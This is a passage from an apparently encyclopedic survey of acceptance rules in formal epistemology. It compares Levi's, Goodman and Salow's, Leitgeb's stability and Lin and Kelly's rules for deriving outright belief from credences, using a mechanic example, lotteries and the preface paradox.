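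Since J has no upper limit, naming the single most likely answer is always permissible. Levi's limit on boldness rules this out in many cases, including Latif's, where Harvard's 30% is above the average of 25%. Dorst and Mandelkern also criticise how Levi's formula ranks the options below the best one. In the table above, with q at 1, a contradiction scores 0 and "the starter motor" scores −0.11, but a contradiction is surely the worse guess. Levi could reply that his theory only has to identify the best option. Dorst and Mandelkern need the whole ranking because they also use it to explain why people sometimes judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts.

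The theory is very permissive about a guess made at 0.40, but it can explain why some guesses seem better than others. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people prefer distinctive guesses, which for some value of J can have a much higher expected value than any rival. At the original credences, "the battery" can be up to about 2.7 times (0.60/0.22) as good as the next-best guess. At 0.40 against 0.35, it can be only about 1.14 times as good. So "the battery" is a comfortable answer mostly because of its lead over the alternatives. The main idea may not need this formula, or even utilities. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, account for the same trade-off without epistemic utility theory, drawing on how scientists treat such trade-offs.

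### Does the answer express a belief?

A mechanic who says "I think it's the battery" at a credence of 0.40 has made a reasonable guess. Holguín (2022) argues in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* that to think something is just to guess it. On this view, to think that p is to choose an answer to the question at hand that entails p when combined with what one is sure of. The choice is rational if every answer it includes is more probable than every answer it leaves out.

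The evidence comes mainly from how people talk. In Dorst's examples, people say that they think it will rain but aren't sure, or that they think Steve will win a lottery in which he has a 48% chance. One objection is that the question "Who do you think will win?" presupposes that you think someone in particular will win, so people who name someone are only playing along. Holguín replies that people don't play along with "Who are you sure will win?"; they naturally answer "No one".

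These cases are hard to explain with a threshold for each proposition, as a horse race shows. One bettor gives horses A, B and C chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, and another gives them 45%, 50% and 5%. The second bettor is more confident that A will win, but only the first can reasonably think it will. Comparing A with its rivals gives this result, but a threshold for "A will win" can't if it is the same for both bettors.

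Holguín's view also preserves closure within a question. Suppose there is a 40% chance that James Bond is in London and a 20% chance for each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. One can say "London" when asked which city he is in, but would say "Germany" when asked which country. Holguín explains that these answer different questions, and that one's thoughts are closed and consistent relative to either question alone.

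One problem for this explanation is that nobody would say "I think he's in London, and I think he's in Germany". Holguín has to say that speakers are partly blind to how "think" depends on a question, and compares this with "can". Ann can speak Finnish in the sense that she could learn it, and can speak only English in the sense that she knows no other language, but we can't sensibly assert both together. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) extends the problem to inquiry. Rational inquiry seems to require that a best guess about "which?" fit with a best guess about "yes or no?". The mechanic whose best guess is "the battery", but who would answer "no" to "Is it the battery?", doesn't meet this requirement. The paper argues that a familiar appeal to shifting contexts doesn't remove the conflict.

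If thinking is the same as believing, then the mechanic believes that the battery is flat. The two are hard to distinguish, since "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is" sounds incoherent. But Holguín accepts that such a belief lacks most of what philosophers expect of belief. Someone who holds it shouldn't assert it flatly, rely on it in reasoning or bet on it at even odds. He also concludes that two people with the same credences can believe different things, because they have chosen different answers.

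Goodman and Salow, in *Belief revision normalized*, have a stronger attitude in mind. They hold that belief aims at knowledge, so nobody should disregard a possibility they have no hope of knowing to be false. Thinking that a particular horse will win doesn't meet this standard.

Part of this dispute is about which attitude should be called "belief". At 0.40, the mechanic can tell the owner "I think it's the battery", but shouldn't order a new one and stop testing the other parts. If outright belief is supposed to let people treat a question as settled, a best guess is too weak to count. This is awkward for Levi too because, as Olsson presents the theory, an inquirer who accepts an answer adds it to their full beliefs, and a high q can lead them to accept an answer that is probably false.

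### Goodman and Salow's rule

One way to avoid improbable beliefs is to require the agent's strongest belief to have a probability of at least some threshold t. In *Normality and Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) add up the answers to a question, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches t. They include equally probable answers together. The agent therefore keeps an answer exactly when the answers more probable than it have a total probability below t.

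With t = 0.75, the mechanic starts with H1 at 0.60, which is too low, and adds H2 to reach 0.82, so the strongest belief is "H1 or H2". The mechanic would stop at H1 if t were 0.60 or lower, and would leave all three parts open if t were above 0.82. If the credences were instead 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a threshold of 0.75 would still give "H1 or H2", and no threshold above 0.40 would give H1 alone.

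Anything that follows from the agent's strongest belief is at least as probable as that belief, so everything the agent believes has a probability of at least t. But a probability above t is not enough for belief. The mechanic has a credence of 0.78 that the starter motor is fine and still doesn't believe it. In a fair lottery all the tickets are equally probable, so the strongest belief includes every ticket as a possible winner, and the agent has no belief about which of them will lose. Statisticians use the same method to summarise a probability distribution by its region of highest density.

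*Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2023) illustrates the rule with a fair coin flipped until it lands heads. The probability that this takes at most six flips is about 0.984, and the probability that it takes at most seven is about 0.992. With t = 0.99, an observer believes that heads will come within seven flips. Tails on the first flip is compatible with everything the observer believes. But after seeing it, the observer believes only that heads will come within the next seven flips, and so gives up the belief that it will come by the seventh flip overall.

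Goodman and Salow think this is the right result. Someone might try to avoid it by having no beliefs about how the flips will go. A million tails in a row would then be compatible with that person's beliefs, but it should still make them stop believing that the coin is fair.

An agent can also gain a belief by learning something they already believed. If t is 0.70, the mechanic initially believes "H1 or H2", and so believes that the fuel pump is fine. A test then confirms that the pump is fine, which raises the credence in H1 to 0.73. This is above the threshold, so the mechanic now believes that the battery is flat. Goodman and Salow explain that the test turns a conclusion that went beyond the evidence into part of the evidence, which can then support further conclusions.

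### The case against Leitgeb's and Lin and Kelly's rules

Leitgeb requires a strongest belief to stay more probable than not on any evidence consistent with it. Suppose an observer of the coin flipper believes that heads will come within seven flips. If the first six landed tails, the belief could still be true, but only if the seventh landed heads. That has a probability of exactly 1/2, so the belief fails the requirement. The same problem arises with any other number of flips, so an observer who follows Leitgeb's requirement can't believe anything about how many flips it will take that isn't already certain. Goodman and Salow, who credit the point to Kelly and Lin, regard this as unacceptable scepticism.

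Leitgeb can reply that we should ask a coarser question. If the question is only whether heads will come within seven flips, "yes" has a probability of about 0.992, and only learning that the answer is "no" would count against it. Goodman and Salow's rule doesn't need a coarser question in the coin case, but it has to give up the principle that compatible evidence never destroys a belief, which is much of the appeal of Leitgeb's theory.

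Goodman and Salow make the opposite objection to Lin and Kelly's rule, that it permits too much. The rule rejects an answer when it is too improbable relative to the most likely one, without checking whether the remaining answers are together probable. Goodman and Salow imagine a computer that will start with probability 0.99999 and then display a random ten-digit number. The question is "Will it fail to start, and if not, which number will it display?" Failing to start has a probability of only 1 in 100,000, but this is about 100,000 times the probability of any one number. Unless the permitted ratio is very large, the rule rejects every number, and the agent concludes that the computer is broken. Levi's rule gives the same result when q is 1.

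Ian Hacking raised a similar case against Levi in 1967. Of 65 decks of cards, 13 are ordinary and 52 are trick decks, each containing 52 copies of a different card. Someone picks a deck at random. The probability that it is ordinary is 1/5, and the probability of any particular trick deck is 1/65. An agent who rejects any answer less than a quarter as probable as the likeliest one believes that the deck is ordinary, and so does an agent whose threshold is slightly above a quarter. The agent then draws a card, say the seven of clubs. The deck must now be either ordinary or the trick deck of sevens of clubs, and the trick deck is four times as probable. The agent with the higher threshold now believes it is the trick deck. Any other card would have had the same effect, so this agent knew in advance that the draw would reverse the belief.

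This can't happen on Goodman and Salow's rule if t is above 1/2. A proposition's present probability is an average of its probabilities after each possible draw, so if every draw would make it improbable, it must be improbable already. With t = 0.75, their agent has no opinion about which kind of deck it is until drawing a card.

This is a strong objection to applying Lin and Kelly's rule to such finely divided questions. They too could ask a coarser question, such as whether the deck is ordinary. The agent would then start out favouring a trick deck, which has probability 4/5. But for some coarse questions, the card drawn changes the relative probabilities of the answers without ruling any of them out. Goodman and Salow show that Lin and Kelly's rule then no longer satisfies several of the principles of belief change that made it attractive.

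### What the rule owes to the question

Goodman and Salow's rule also depends on the choice of question. If the question is whether the computer will fail to start and, if not, which number it will display, their agent can't believe that the computer will start. The single most likely answer is that it won't, so the agent must leave that answer open. The ten billion numbers are equally probable, so the agent leaves them all open too. To get the natural belief that the computer will start, Goodman and Salow have to ask only whether it will.

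The mechanic's beliefs shift in the same way. With t = 0.75, the mechanic doesn't rule out the starter motor when the question is which part has failed. When the question is only whether the starter motor has failed, "no" has a credence of 0.78, so the mechanic believes it hasn't failed. Goodman and Salow give another example, in which ten people each flip a coin until it lands heads. With the same threshold, someone who asks how many tails there will be in total believes there will be between 5 and 14. Someone who asks how many rounds everyone will need to finish can conclude only that it will take between 2 and 50.

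Goodman and Salow say that the context supplies the question, but they leave explaining how to future work. The preface paradox shows why that explanation matters. Suppose the question is exactly which of the author's twenty-two independent claims, each with a credence of 0.9, are true. The most likely answer, that all of them are, has a probability of about 0.10. Adding the answers with one or two errors raises the total to about 0.62, and adding those with three raises it to about 0.83. With t = 0.75, the author believes that the book contains at most three errors, but doesn't believe any particular claim in it.

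When asked about a single claim, the author can say "I believe that", because 0.9 is above the threshold for that question. Goodman and Salow accept that many such reports can be true, each relative to its own question. But on their view, the author doesn't believe all twenty-two claims relative to any one question at this threshold, because their conjunction has a probability of only about 0.10.

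## Leitgeb's stability rule

Under Goodman and Salow's rule, an agent can lose a belief after learning something compatible with it. Leitgeb wants rational beliefs to be harder to lose, so he requires an agent's strongest belief to be stable. In *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* (2012), he relates this idea to Brian Skyrms's work from the late 1970s on resilient probabilities.

The mechanic has a practical reason to want beliefs like this. Someone who has ordered a part based on a diagnosis would not want that diagnosis to become improbable after the next test, unless the test rules it out. Leitgeb also argues, more surprisingly, that the requirement lets an agent keep closure, the probability axioms and a Lockean threshold together.

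### What makes a proposition stable

Given a threshold r that is at least 1/2 and below 1, a proposition X is stable at r if c(X | E) is above r for every proposition E that is consistent with X and has positive credence.

Checking every possible E would take a long time, but only the worst case matters. Evidence lowers the credence in X most when it excludes all of X except its least probable answer and excludes nothing outside X. If x is that least probable answer and o is the total credence outside X, this evidence leaves X with a credence of

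c(x) / (c(x) + o).

When o is positive, this is above r exactly when

c(x) > r/(1 − r) × o.

X is stable when every answer in it has a credence more than r/(1 − r) times the total credence of the answers outside it. X is also stable when every answer outside it has zero credence, because the agent is then certain of X and no compatible evidence can change that. The multiplier r/(1 − r) is 1 when r is 0.5, 3 when r is 0.75, and 9 when r is 0.9.

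For the mechanic, with credences of 0.60 in the battery, 0.22 in the starter motor and 0.18 in the fuel pump, the worst cases are:

| Proposition | Credence now | Credence outside it | Lowest credence on compatible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (battery) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| H2 (starter motor) | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| H3 (fuel pump) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| H1 or H2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
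| H1 or H3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| H2 or H3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| H1, H2 or H3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Each proposition is stable at any threshold below the number in the last column of its row. At r = 0.5, the stable propositions are H1, "H1 or H2" and the proposition that one of the three parts has failed, which is certain. "H1 or H3" is not stable, although it is more probable than H1. If the mechanic found the battery fully charged, her credence in "H1 or H3" would fall to 0.45. Her credence in H1 can't fall below 0.60 unless the evidence rules H1 out.

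### Finding the strongest stable proposition

Under the stability rule, which Leitgeb proposed in 2013, an agent should believe the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it. Only the agent's strongest belief has to be stable. For example, at r = 0.5 the mechanic believes H1 and therefore also believes "H1 or H3", which isn't stable.

The rule needs there to be a single strongest stable proposition, and there always is one. Since r is at least 1/2, every answer in a stable proposition is more probable than all the answers outside it put together. Leaving aside answers with no credence at all, a stable proposition therefore always consists of the most probable answers, down to some cut-off. Any two such propositions are nested, one inside the other, so one of them is the smallest. This also gives a quick way to find it:

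1. List the answers that have positive credence, from the most to the least probable.
2. Take the first answer, and compare its credence with r/(1 − r) times the total credence of the answers below it.
3. If its credence is greater, stop. If not, take the next answer as well and compare its credence in the same way with the total of those still below it.
4. The answers taken by the time the procedure stops make up the strongest stable proposition. If it reaches the end of the list, the agent believes only what is certain.

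Each step tests only the latest answer because it is the least probable one taken so far. A question with 20 answers therefore needs at most 20 comparisons, although there are more than a million propositions about it.

At r = 0.5, the mechanic compares 0.60 with 0.40 and stops, believing that the battery is flat. At r = 0.75, the multiplier is 3, so the mechanic compares 0.60 with 1.20, then 0.22 with 0.54, and believes only that one of the three parts has failed. The mechanic doesn't rule out the fuel pump, because the probability of "H1 or H2" would drop from 0.82 to 0.55 if the battery turned out to be charged.

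When r is below 0.60, the mechanic's strongest belief is H1. When r is 0.60 or higher, the mechanic suspends judgement about all three parts. No setting of r makes "H1 or H2" the strongest belief, whereas Levi's rule and Goodman and Salow's rule both have settings that narrow the fault down to two parts.

Other credences give more gradual results. Leitgeb's example has seven answers, with credences of 0.54, 0.342, 0.058, 0.03994, 0.018, 0.002 and 0.00006. At r = 0.5, the first answer is stable alone, and so are the first two together. The first three are not, because 0.058 is slightly less than 0.06, the total of the other four. Taking the first four or more also gives a stable proposition.

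The example comes from Jon Dorling's 1979 analysis of how scientists should respond to an observation of the moon's acceleration. After the observation, their credence is about 0.90 in the relevant part of Newtonian mechanics and 0.003 in the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction is negligible. At r = 3/4, Leitgeb's theory lets them believe the mechanics and reject the auxiliary hypothesis. Dorling used definite numbers only to simplify the mathematics and thought his qualitative conclusions didn't depend on them. Leitgeb likewise finds outright beliefs useful because they record such conclusions without the numbers.

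### Leitgeb's theorem

Leitgeb proved that the three demands behind the lottery paradox are compatible if the Lockean threshold can depend on the agent's credences. Suppose the credences obey the probability axioms and the question has finitely many answers. The agent's beliefs are then consistent and closed, and consist of exactly the propositions with a credence of at least some s above 1/2, if and only if two conditions hold:

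- The agent's strongest belief is stable at r = 1/2, and the agent believes exactly what follows from it.
- If the agent is certain of the strongest belief, it is the strongest proposition of which the agent is certain.

The proof is short. Let X be the strongest belief and o the credence outside it. We can set the Lockean threshold s equal to the credence in X, which is 1 − o. (A lower threshold could work too, but only if no proposition has a credence between it and 1 − o.)

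First assume that the beliefs are closed and fit the threshold. For any answer x in X, the agent hasn't ruled x out, so doesn't believe not-x. The credence in not-x, 1 − c(x), must therefore be below the threshold, 1 − o, so c(x) is greater than o. This holds for every answer in X, which is the test for stability at r = 1/2.

Suppose X passes this test. Whatever follows from X is at least as probable as X, so it reaches the threshold. A proposition that doesn't follow from X leaves out at least one answer x in X. Its credence is then at most 1 − c(x), which is less than 1 − o, so it falls below the threshold. The threshold therefore selects exactly the consequences of X. The second condition covers the case where o is 0 by ensuring that every answer in X has positive credence.

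For the mechanic at r = 0.5, X is H1 and the Lockean threshold is 0.60. The propositions that meet this threshold are exactly the consequences of H1, namely H1 itself at 0.60, "H1 or H3" at 0.78, "H1 or H2" at 0.82, and the certain proposition at 1.

A less certain mechanic with credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 can't use the same threshold of 0.60. All three two-part propositions would reach it, and believing all of them would be inconsistent because together they rule out every part. The stability rule makes "H1 or H2" the strongest belief and raises the Lockean threshold to 0.75.

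The first mechanic therefore believes H1 at a credence of 0.60, while the second doesn't believe "H1 or H3" at 0.65. Someone who thinks that belief only requires enough confidence will find these different standards arbitrary. Leitgeb can reply that the cases differ because finding the battery charged would reduce the second mechanic's 0.65 to about 0.42, whereas evidence compatible with H1 can only raise the first mechanic's 0.60.

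The theory therefore has two thresholds. An agent chooses r in advance as a standard of resilience, but the Lockean threshold s depends on the agent's credences. The theorem uses r = 1/2. A proposition that is stable at a higher r is also stable at 1/2, so an agent who cautiously chooses a higher r still satisfies all three demands.

Leitgeb gives other arguments for stability. One starts from what an agent should believe on a supposition. Another presents stable beliefs as an error-minimizing approximation to the credences.

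### The lottery

In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, the agent has a credence of 0.01 that any given ticket will win. If the agent ruled out one or more tickets, those excluded would have a total credence of at least 0.01, and no remaining ticket would have a higher credence. The agent's strongest belief would then fail the stability test at every r. The only stable proposition is therefore that one of the 100 tickets will win, and the Lockean threshold rises to 1. The agent has a credence of 0.99 that ticket 1 will lose but doesn't believe it, so the lottery paradox doesn't arise. The same is true of any fair lottery with at least two tickets.

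A credence of 0.99 that ticket 1 will lose isn't enough for belief, because the agent could learn that ticket 1 or ticket 2 had won. "Ticket 1 will lose" would still be possible, but its credence would fall to exactly 1/2. Leitgeb thinks the resulting caution is sensible, because equal credences give the agent hardly any indication of what to believe.

If the question is only whether ticket 1 will win, the agent can believe that it will lose, because the 0.99 probability of losing is stable when there are only two possible answers. Every rule that keeps closure raises the problem of how much beliefs should depend on how the question is divided.

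### From a rule to a constraint

Leitgeb later weakened the theory in *The Humean Thesis on Belief* (2015) and a 2017 book. He still requires the agent's strongest belief to be stable, but no longer requires it to be the strongest stable proposition. The Humean thesis is named after David Hume, who described belief as a firm and steady conception of an idea.

One formulation of the Humean thesis is that an agent should believe exactly those propositions that remain highly probable given anything the agent doesn't disbelieve. Belief appears on both sides of this condition, so more than one belief set can satisfy it. At r = 0.5, the mechanic may have any of three strongest beliefs:

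| Strongest belief | Lockean threshold | Stability rule | Humean thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.60 | Required | Permitted |
| H1 or H2 | 0.82 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| H1, H2 or H3 | 1.00 | Forbidden | Permitted |

"H1 or H3" still cannot be the mechanic's strongest belief. If it were, the threshold would be 0.78, and the mechanic would also have to believe "H1 or H2", which has a credence of 0.82. By closure, the mechanic would then have to believe H1, which has a credence of only 0.60.

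The stability rule is an acceptance rule because, once r is fixed, it returns a single belief set for any credences. The Humean thesis is weaker, since it only restricts which beliefs and credences can go together. Leitgeb leaves the choice among the permitted belief sets to the context, including what is at stake and what the agent is paying attention to. For example, the mechanic might believe H1 if the battery is cheap, but might believe only "H1 or H2" or suspend judgement if replacing it meant dismantling half the car. The weaker thesis also gives Leitgeb more freedom in describing how beliefs change with evidence.

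The case for the original rule is that it uses all the resilience the credences provide. Mierzewski motivates it in several ways. If resiliently high probability suffices for belief, and beliefs are closed, the agent has to believe the strongest stable proposition. We can also treat r as the agent's standard for high probability, in which case the rule has the agent believe as many propositions above r as possible without giving up stability.

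Mierzewski also points out that the Humean thesis is a weak constraint, because an agent can always satisfy it by choosing a threshold of 1 and believing only what is certain. We therefore need a separate account of when an agent should believe things that are less than certain. Leitgeb only begins to give one when he appeals to stakes and attention.

### Does stability permit too few beliefs?

In *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, Hans Rott (2017) argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, because even an agent who is as bold as stability allows will often believe too little. To measure this, Rott calculated the probability that credences picked at random over three or four answers allow the agent to believe anything uncertain.

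Douven and Rott considered three or four answers far too few to represent what a person believes, so in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs* they used computer simulation to extend the calculation to as many as 1,000. By one estimate, a person has about a million pieces of knowledge. If these were independent, describing every combination would take roughly 10^301,030 possibilities, though evidence excludes many of them.

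They drew at least a million sets of credences for each number of answers, treating all possible sets as equally likely. With the threshold at 0.9, the share that allowed at least one uncertain belief was:

| Number of answers | Lockean rule | Lin and Kelly's rule | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 39% | 18% |
| 4 | 78% | 54% | 16% |
| 10 | 100% | 94% | 13% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 12% |

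The figures for stability level off slightly above 1/9, and the reason makes the result worse for Leitgeb. In about 96% of the cases with 1,000 answers where stability allowed an uncertain belief, it allowed the agent to rule out the single least probable answer. At a threshold of 0.9, this requires that answer to have less than a ninth of the credence of the second least probable. When there are many answers, the ratio of these two credences is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is below 1/9 about one time in nine.

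The comparison with the Lockean rule is less damaging than it looks. With more than ten answers, at least one must have a credence below 0.1, so at a threshold of 0.9 the Lockean rule always lets the agent believe that this answer is false. Such beliefs cause the lottery paradox, so a defender of closure won't count them in the Lockean rule's favor. The comparison with Lin and Kelly's rule is more damaging, because that rule also keeps closure.

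Leitgeb can partly reply by setting r at 1/2, which he suggests is always possible. The agent can then rule out the least probable answer as long as it is less probable than the next one, and randomly chosen credences almost always meet this condition. But the agent still doesn't learn much. With many answers and random credences, the chance that the agent can rule out the two least probable answers together is only about one in two, and the chance for the four least probable is about one in 24.

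The preface paradox raises the same difficulty without random credences. Suppose the author asks which of the book's twenty-two claims are true, where the claims are independent and each has a credence of 0.9. At r = 0.5, the only uncertain belief that stability permits about this question is that at least one claim is true. The author can rule out the possibility that all twenty-two are false, because any combination with one true claim is nine times as probable. But the author can't also rule out the combinations with one true claim, because there are twenty-two of them and together they are more probable than any single combination with two. Stability rules out belief in any higher minimum for a similar reason. At r = 0.9, the author can't even believe that at least one claim is true. Under Goodman and Salow's rule with a threshold of 0.75, the author could believe that the book contains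 at most three errors.

The difficulty follows from the theorem, since each answer the agent leaves open must be more probable than all the answers the agent rules out combined. If the Lockean threshold is 0.9, the agent rules out answers with a total credence of 0.1, so each open answer needs a credence above 0.1, and at most eight answers can be open. To leave 100 answers open and still believe something uncertain, an agent needs a threshold above 0.99. Gerhard Schurz argued in 2017 that an ideal match between beliefs and credences is possible only in small, coarsely divided systems of belief. Anyone who keeps both closure and a Lockean threshold must accept this limit. Goodman and Salow avoid it by giving up the Lockean threshold.

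Leitgeb can still question whether randomly chosen credences are a fair test. Investigation tends to make a few answers much more probable than the rest. In the moon example, almost every answer is more probable than all the less probable answers combined, and credences like these support many stable beliefs. How often people's credences follow this pattern is an empirical question that random sampling can't settle. Leitgeb can also say that an author normally thinks about one claim at a time, just as the mechanic thinks about three parts rather than every possible condition of the car. That makes stability more plausible for small questions, but it doesn't give the author a useful belief about the book as a whole.

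### Buses and uneven lotteries

Julia Staffel objects that Leitgeb's stability theory sometimes permits too many beliefs. In *Beliefs, buses and lotteries* (2015), she tests it against two proposed constraints: that it is irrational to believe that a particular lottery ticket will lose, and that it is irrational to believe anything on purely statistical evidence.

At first the theory seems to handle Buchak's bus case well. Suppose that in the statistical version there are 90 blue buses and 10 red ones, all equally likely to have hit the car, as in a fair lottery. "A blue bus did it" then has a credence of 0.9 but isn't stable, because each blue bus has a credence of only 0.01, less than the red buses' total of 0.1. In the version with the witness, it is more natural to ask only whether the bus was blue or red. "A blue bus did it" is then stable with the same credence of 0.9, and the agent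 may believe it, as Buchak wanted.

Staffel shows that this success depends on the tickets having equal chances. Suppose six tickets have chances of winning of 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. At r = 0.5, the strongest stable proposition is that ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win, because ticket 2's chance of 0.3 is greater than the other four tickets' combined chance of 0.2. The rule therefore lets the holder of ticket 3 believe that it will lose, despite its 11% chance of winning, but doesn't let the holder of a ticket in a fair 100-ticket lottery believe the same when the chance of winning is only 1%.

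Suppose that 99 tickets in a lottery of 100 have equal chances of winning and the last has a slightly lower chance. At r = 0.5, the stability rule requires the agent to believe that the last ticket will lose, and forbids the same belief about any other ticket. It is hard to see why such a small difference should matter so much. A higher r would prevent this particular result, but would lead to the scepticism that worries Rott.

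In another of Staffel's examples, one of six spectators at a football match got in by jumping the fence. The only evidence is how common fence-jumping was in each spectator's section, and it gives the same credences as in the ticket example. The stability rule then permits the belief that the first or second spectator did it, and so that the other four are innocent. Statistics shouldn't justify outright belief here if they can't in the bus case.

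The 2013 stability rule cannot avoid these verdicts if r is 0.5. Staffel notes that the same is true of a similar theory by Horacio Arló-Costa and Arthur Paul Pedersen. Under the Humean thesis, however, Leitgeb can say that the context raises the Lockean threshold to 1. Someone who thinks about a lottery ticket usually realises that their evidence would be the same if that ticket were the winner. This isn't true of someone who has read in the newspaper that another ticket won. Attention to the possibility that the ticket is the winner might make an agent unwilling to believe anything uncertain about the draw.

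Staffel replies that if attention and stakes stop people from believing lottery propositions in every case, they do so whether or not the propositions are stable, which makes Leitgeb's explanation of the fair lottery unnecessary. Leitgeb could instead treat stability as a first filter and let context determine which of the stable propositions an agent believes. But the filter also removes some beliefs that seem reasonable. In one of Staffel's cases, the stability rule permits an agent to believe a proposition with a credence of 0.76, but not once the agent also considers how an unrelated coin landed, which divides the possibilities more finely.

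Much of this objection also applies to other rules. We can take any set of credences that leaves the agent uncertain and invent a lottery or a set of statistics to match it, so no rule based only on credences can respect both constraints unless it requires certainty for belief. Philosophers also disagree about the constraints, and some think it is rational to believe that one's ticket in a huge lottery has lost. But Staffel's examples do weaken the claim that stability explains what is wrong with lottery beliefs. An explanation based on equal chances can't be right if people hesitate just as much when the chances are unequal.

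### Must one kind of belief do everything?

Leitgeb's wider theory of outright belief covers action, learning, assertion and reasoning from suppositions. *Lecture 3* of his 2014 lectures is on stability and action. He argues for the Humean thesis by listing the roles that beliefs must play and the norms they should satisfy, then aims to show that only stable beliefs can meet all of these requirements.

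Pettigrew (2015), in *Pluralism about Belief States*, doubts that beliefs play all the roles Leitgeb gives them, and that they need the properties Leitgeb thinks those roles require. He also asks why a single kind of state should play all the roles. If people have yes-or-no attitudes in addition to credences, they may have several kinds, each playing some of the roles and satisfying some of the norms. He argues that the usual reasons for thinking such attitudes exist support several kinds just as well as one.

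The mechanic might have three different attitudes. One might be a Lockean belief, used to say whether the starter motor is probably fine. Another might be a closed set of working assumptions for planning the repair. A third might be whatever the mechanic is prepared to assert to the owner without qualification, for which a credence of 0.60 in the battery is surely too low. No single attitude would then have to be closed, match a Lockean threshold and license assertion, so the theorem, though still true, would no longer give the mechanic a reason to make beliefs stable.

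Leitgeb could answer that a single kind of belief is simpler to manage. The mechanic who tells the owner that the battery is flat normally also orders a battery and stops testing the other parts, and keeping a separate list of conclusions for each activity would be awkward. This is a reasonable defence if outright belief is meant to save effort. It is weaker against someone who, like Dorst, distinguishes between thinking that something is so and being sure of it, because that person seems to manage two kinds of attitude without much trouble.

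## Lin and Kelly's odds-threshold rule

Outright beliefs save the mechanic little effort if every test result means recalculating the credences and working out the beliefs from them again. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, therefore look for an acceptance rule that comes with a way of revising beliefs directly.

### Tracking

When an agent receives evidence E, there are two routes to a new belief set. The agent can condition the credences on E and then apply the acceptance rule. Alternatively, the agent can apply the acceptance rule first, put the credences aside, and revise the resulting beliefs on E. A rule tracks conditioning if the two routes always end in the same place. Let A(p) be the strongest belief that the rule gives for credences p, let p|E be those credences after conditioning on E, and let R_p(E) be the strongest belief that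 an agent who began with p reaches by direct revision. Tracking then requires

R_p(E) = A(p|E)

for all credences p and all evidence E with positive credence.

An agent whose rule tracks conditioning needs the credences only at the start. After that, the agent can reason with propositions alone and still reach the beliefs a Bayesian would reach by conditioning. Without tracking, Lin and Kelly argue, outright beliefs merely reflect the probabilities, which change by their own rules.

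One can satisfy the definition trivially by stipulating that "revising on E" means conditioning on E and applying the acceptance rule again. But that saves no effort, so the revision method has to work without consulting the probabilities each time.

### Two riddles for threshold rules

Suppose the three tickets in a lottery have chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. An agent believes everything with a credence of at least 3/4, along with whatever follows from those beliefs. The agent has a credence of 3/4 that ticket 2 will lose and 3/4 that ticket 3 will lose, so it believes both and concludes that ticket 1 will win (H1). These beliefs are consistent, so the lottery paradox doesn't arise.

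The organisers then withdraw ticket 3. Conditioning on this changes the credences to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The credence that ticket 2 will lose has fallen from 3/4 to 2/3, so the agent stops believing it and has to give up H1 as well. Yet the news raised ticket 1's chance of winning, and the agent already believed that ticket 3 would lose.

Under the principle Lin and Kelly call hypothetico-deductive monotonicity, learning a consequence of something you believe shouldn't make you stop believing it. It would be strange for a scientist to abandon a theory after observing what it predicts.

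A higher threshold doesn't help. For any threshold t between 2/3 and 1, an agent with credences of 2t − 1, 1 − t and 1 − t believes H1. Withdrawing ticket 3 raises the credence in H1 to (2t − 1)/t, which is below t because (1 − t)² is positive. At a threshold of 0.99, the credence in H1 rises from 0.98 to slightly under 0.99, and the agent stops believing H1.

Levi's 1967 rule does no better on the original numbers, although it maximises expected utility. With boldness q = 1 and three answers, the cut-off is 1/3. The agent first rejects tickets 2 and 3, which have credences of 1/4 each, and believes H1. After the withdrawal, ticket 2 has a credence of exactly 1/3, so the agent keeps it and believes only that ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win. The agent would also keep ticket 2 without an exact tie. For example, if ticket 2 had started at 0.26 and ticket 3 at 0.24, ticket 2 would have risen to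 0.34. But the result does depend on still counting three answers. An agent who removes the withdrawn ticket from the question has a cut-off of 1/2 and still believes H1.

One might try to repair the threshold rule by making it easier to name a single answer and harder to rule one out. Suppose the mechanic believes that a particular part has failed if its credence is at least 0.70, and that the fault lies in one of two parts if their combined credence is at least 0.80. With three possible answers, no credences then produce the first riddle.

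The repair leads to a second problem. Say the mechanic has credences of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18 that the fault is in the battery, the starter motor and the fuel pump. The mechanic believes that the fault is in the battery or the starter motor, which has credence 0.82, but doesn't believe that the starter motor is fine, which has credence of only 0.78. The mechanic is about to test the pump. If it works, the credence that the battery is flat will rise to 0.73, so the mechanic will believe that the battery is flat and the starter motor is fine. If the pump has failed, the mechanic will also believe that the starter motor is fine, since only one part is at fault. The mechanic will therefore believe that the starter motor is fine whatever the test shows, but doesn't believe it now.

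This violates a principle that Lin and Kelly call case reasoning, which people rely on when they defend a policy by arguing that it will work either way. Lin and Kelly show that with three or more answers, every combination of thresholds below 1 leads to one riddle or the other.

The reason is geometrical. Credences over three answers can be drawn as points in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty in one answer. Learning that an answer is false moves the point along a straight line from that answer's corner to the opposite side. A rule that rejects an answer when its credence falls below a fixed threshold has a boundary parallel to a side of the triangle, and these lines can cross it. An agent who starts just inside the region where the rule accepts H1 can therefore leave it on learning that a rival answer is false, even though this raises the agent's credence in H1.

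The second riddle is less troubling than the first, because not everybody accepts case reasoning. Goodman and Salow's rule also violates case reasoning here if its threshold is 0.70. They would accept this violation, because a test result can support conclusions that the mechanic couldn't draw before.

### Adding the news to the old beliefs

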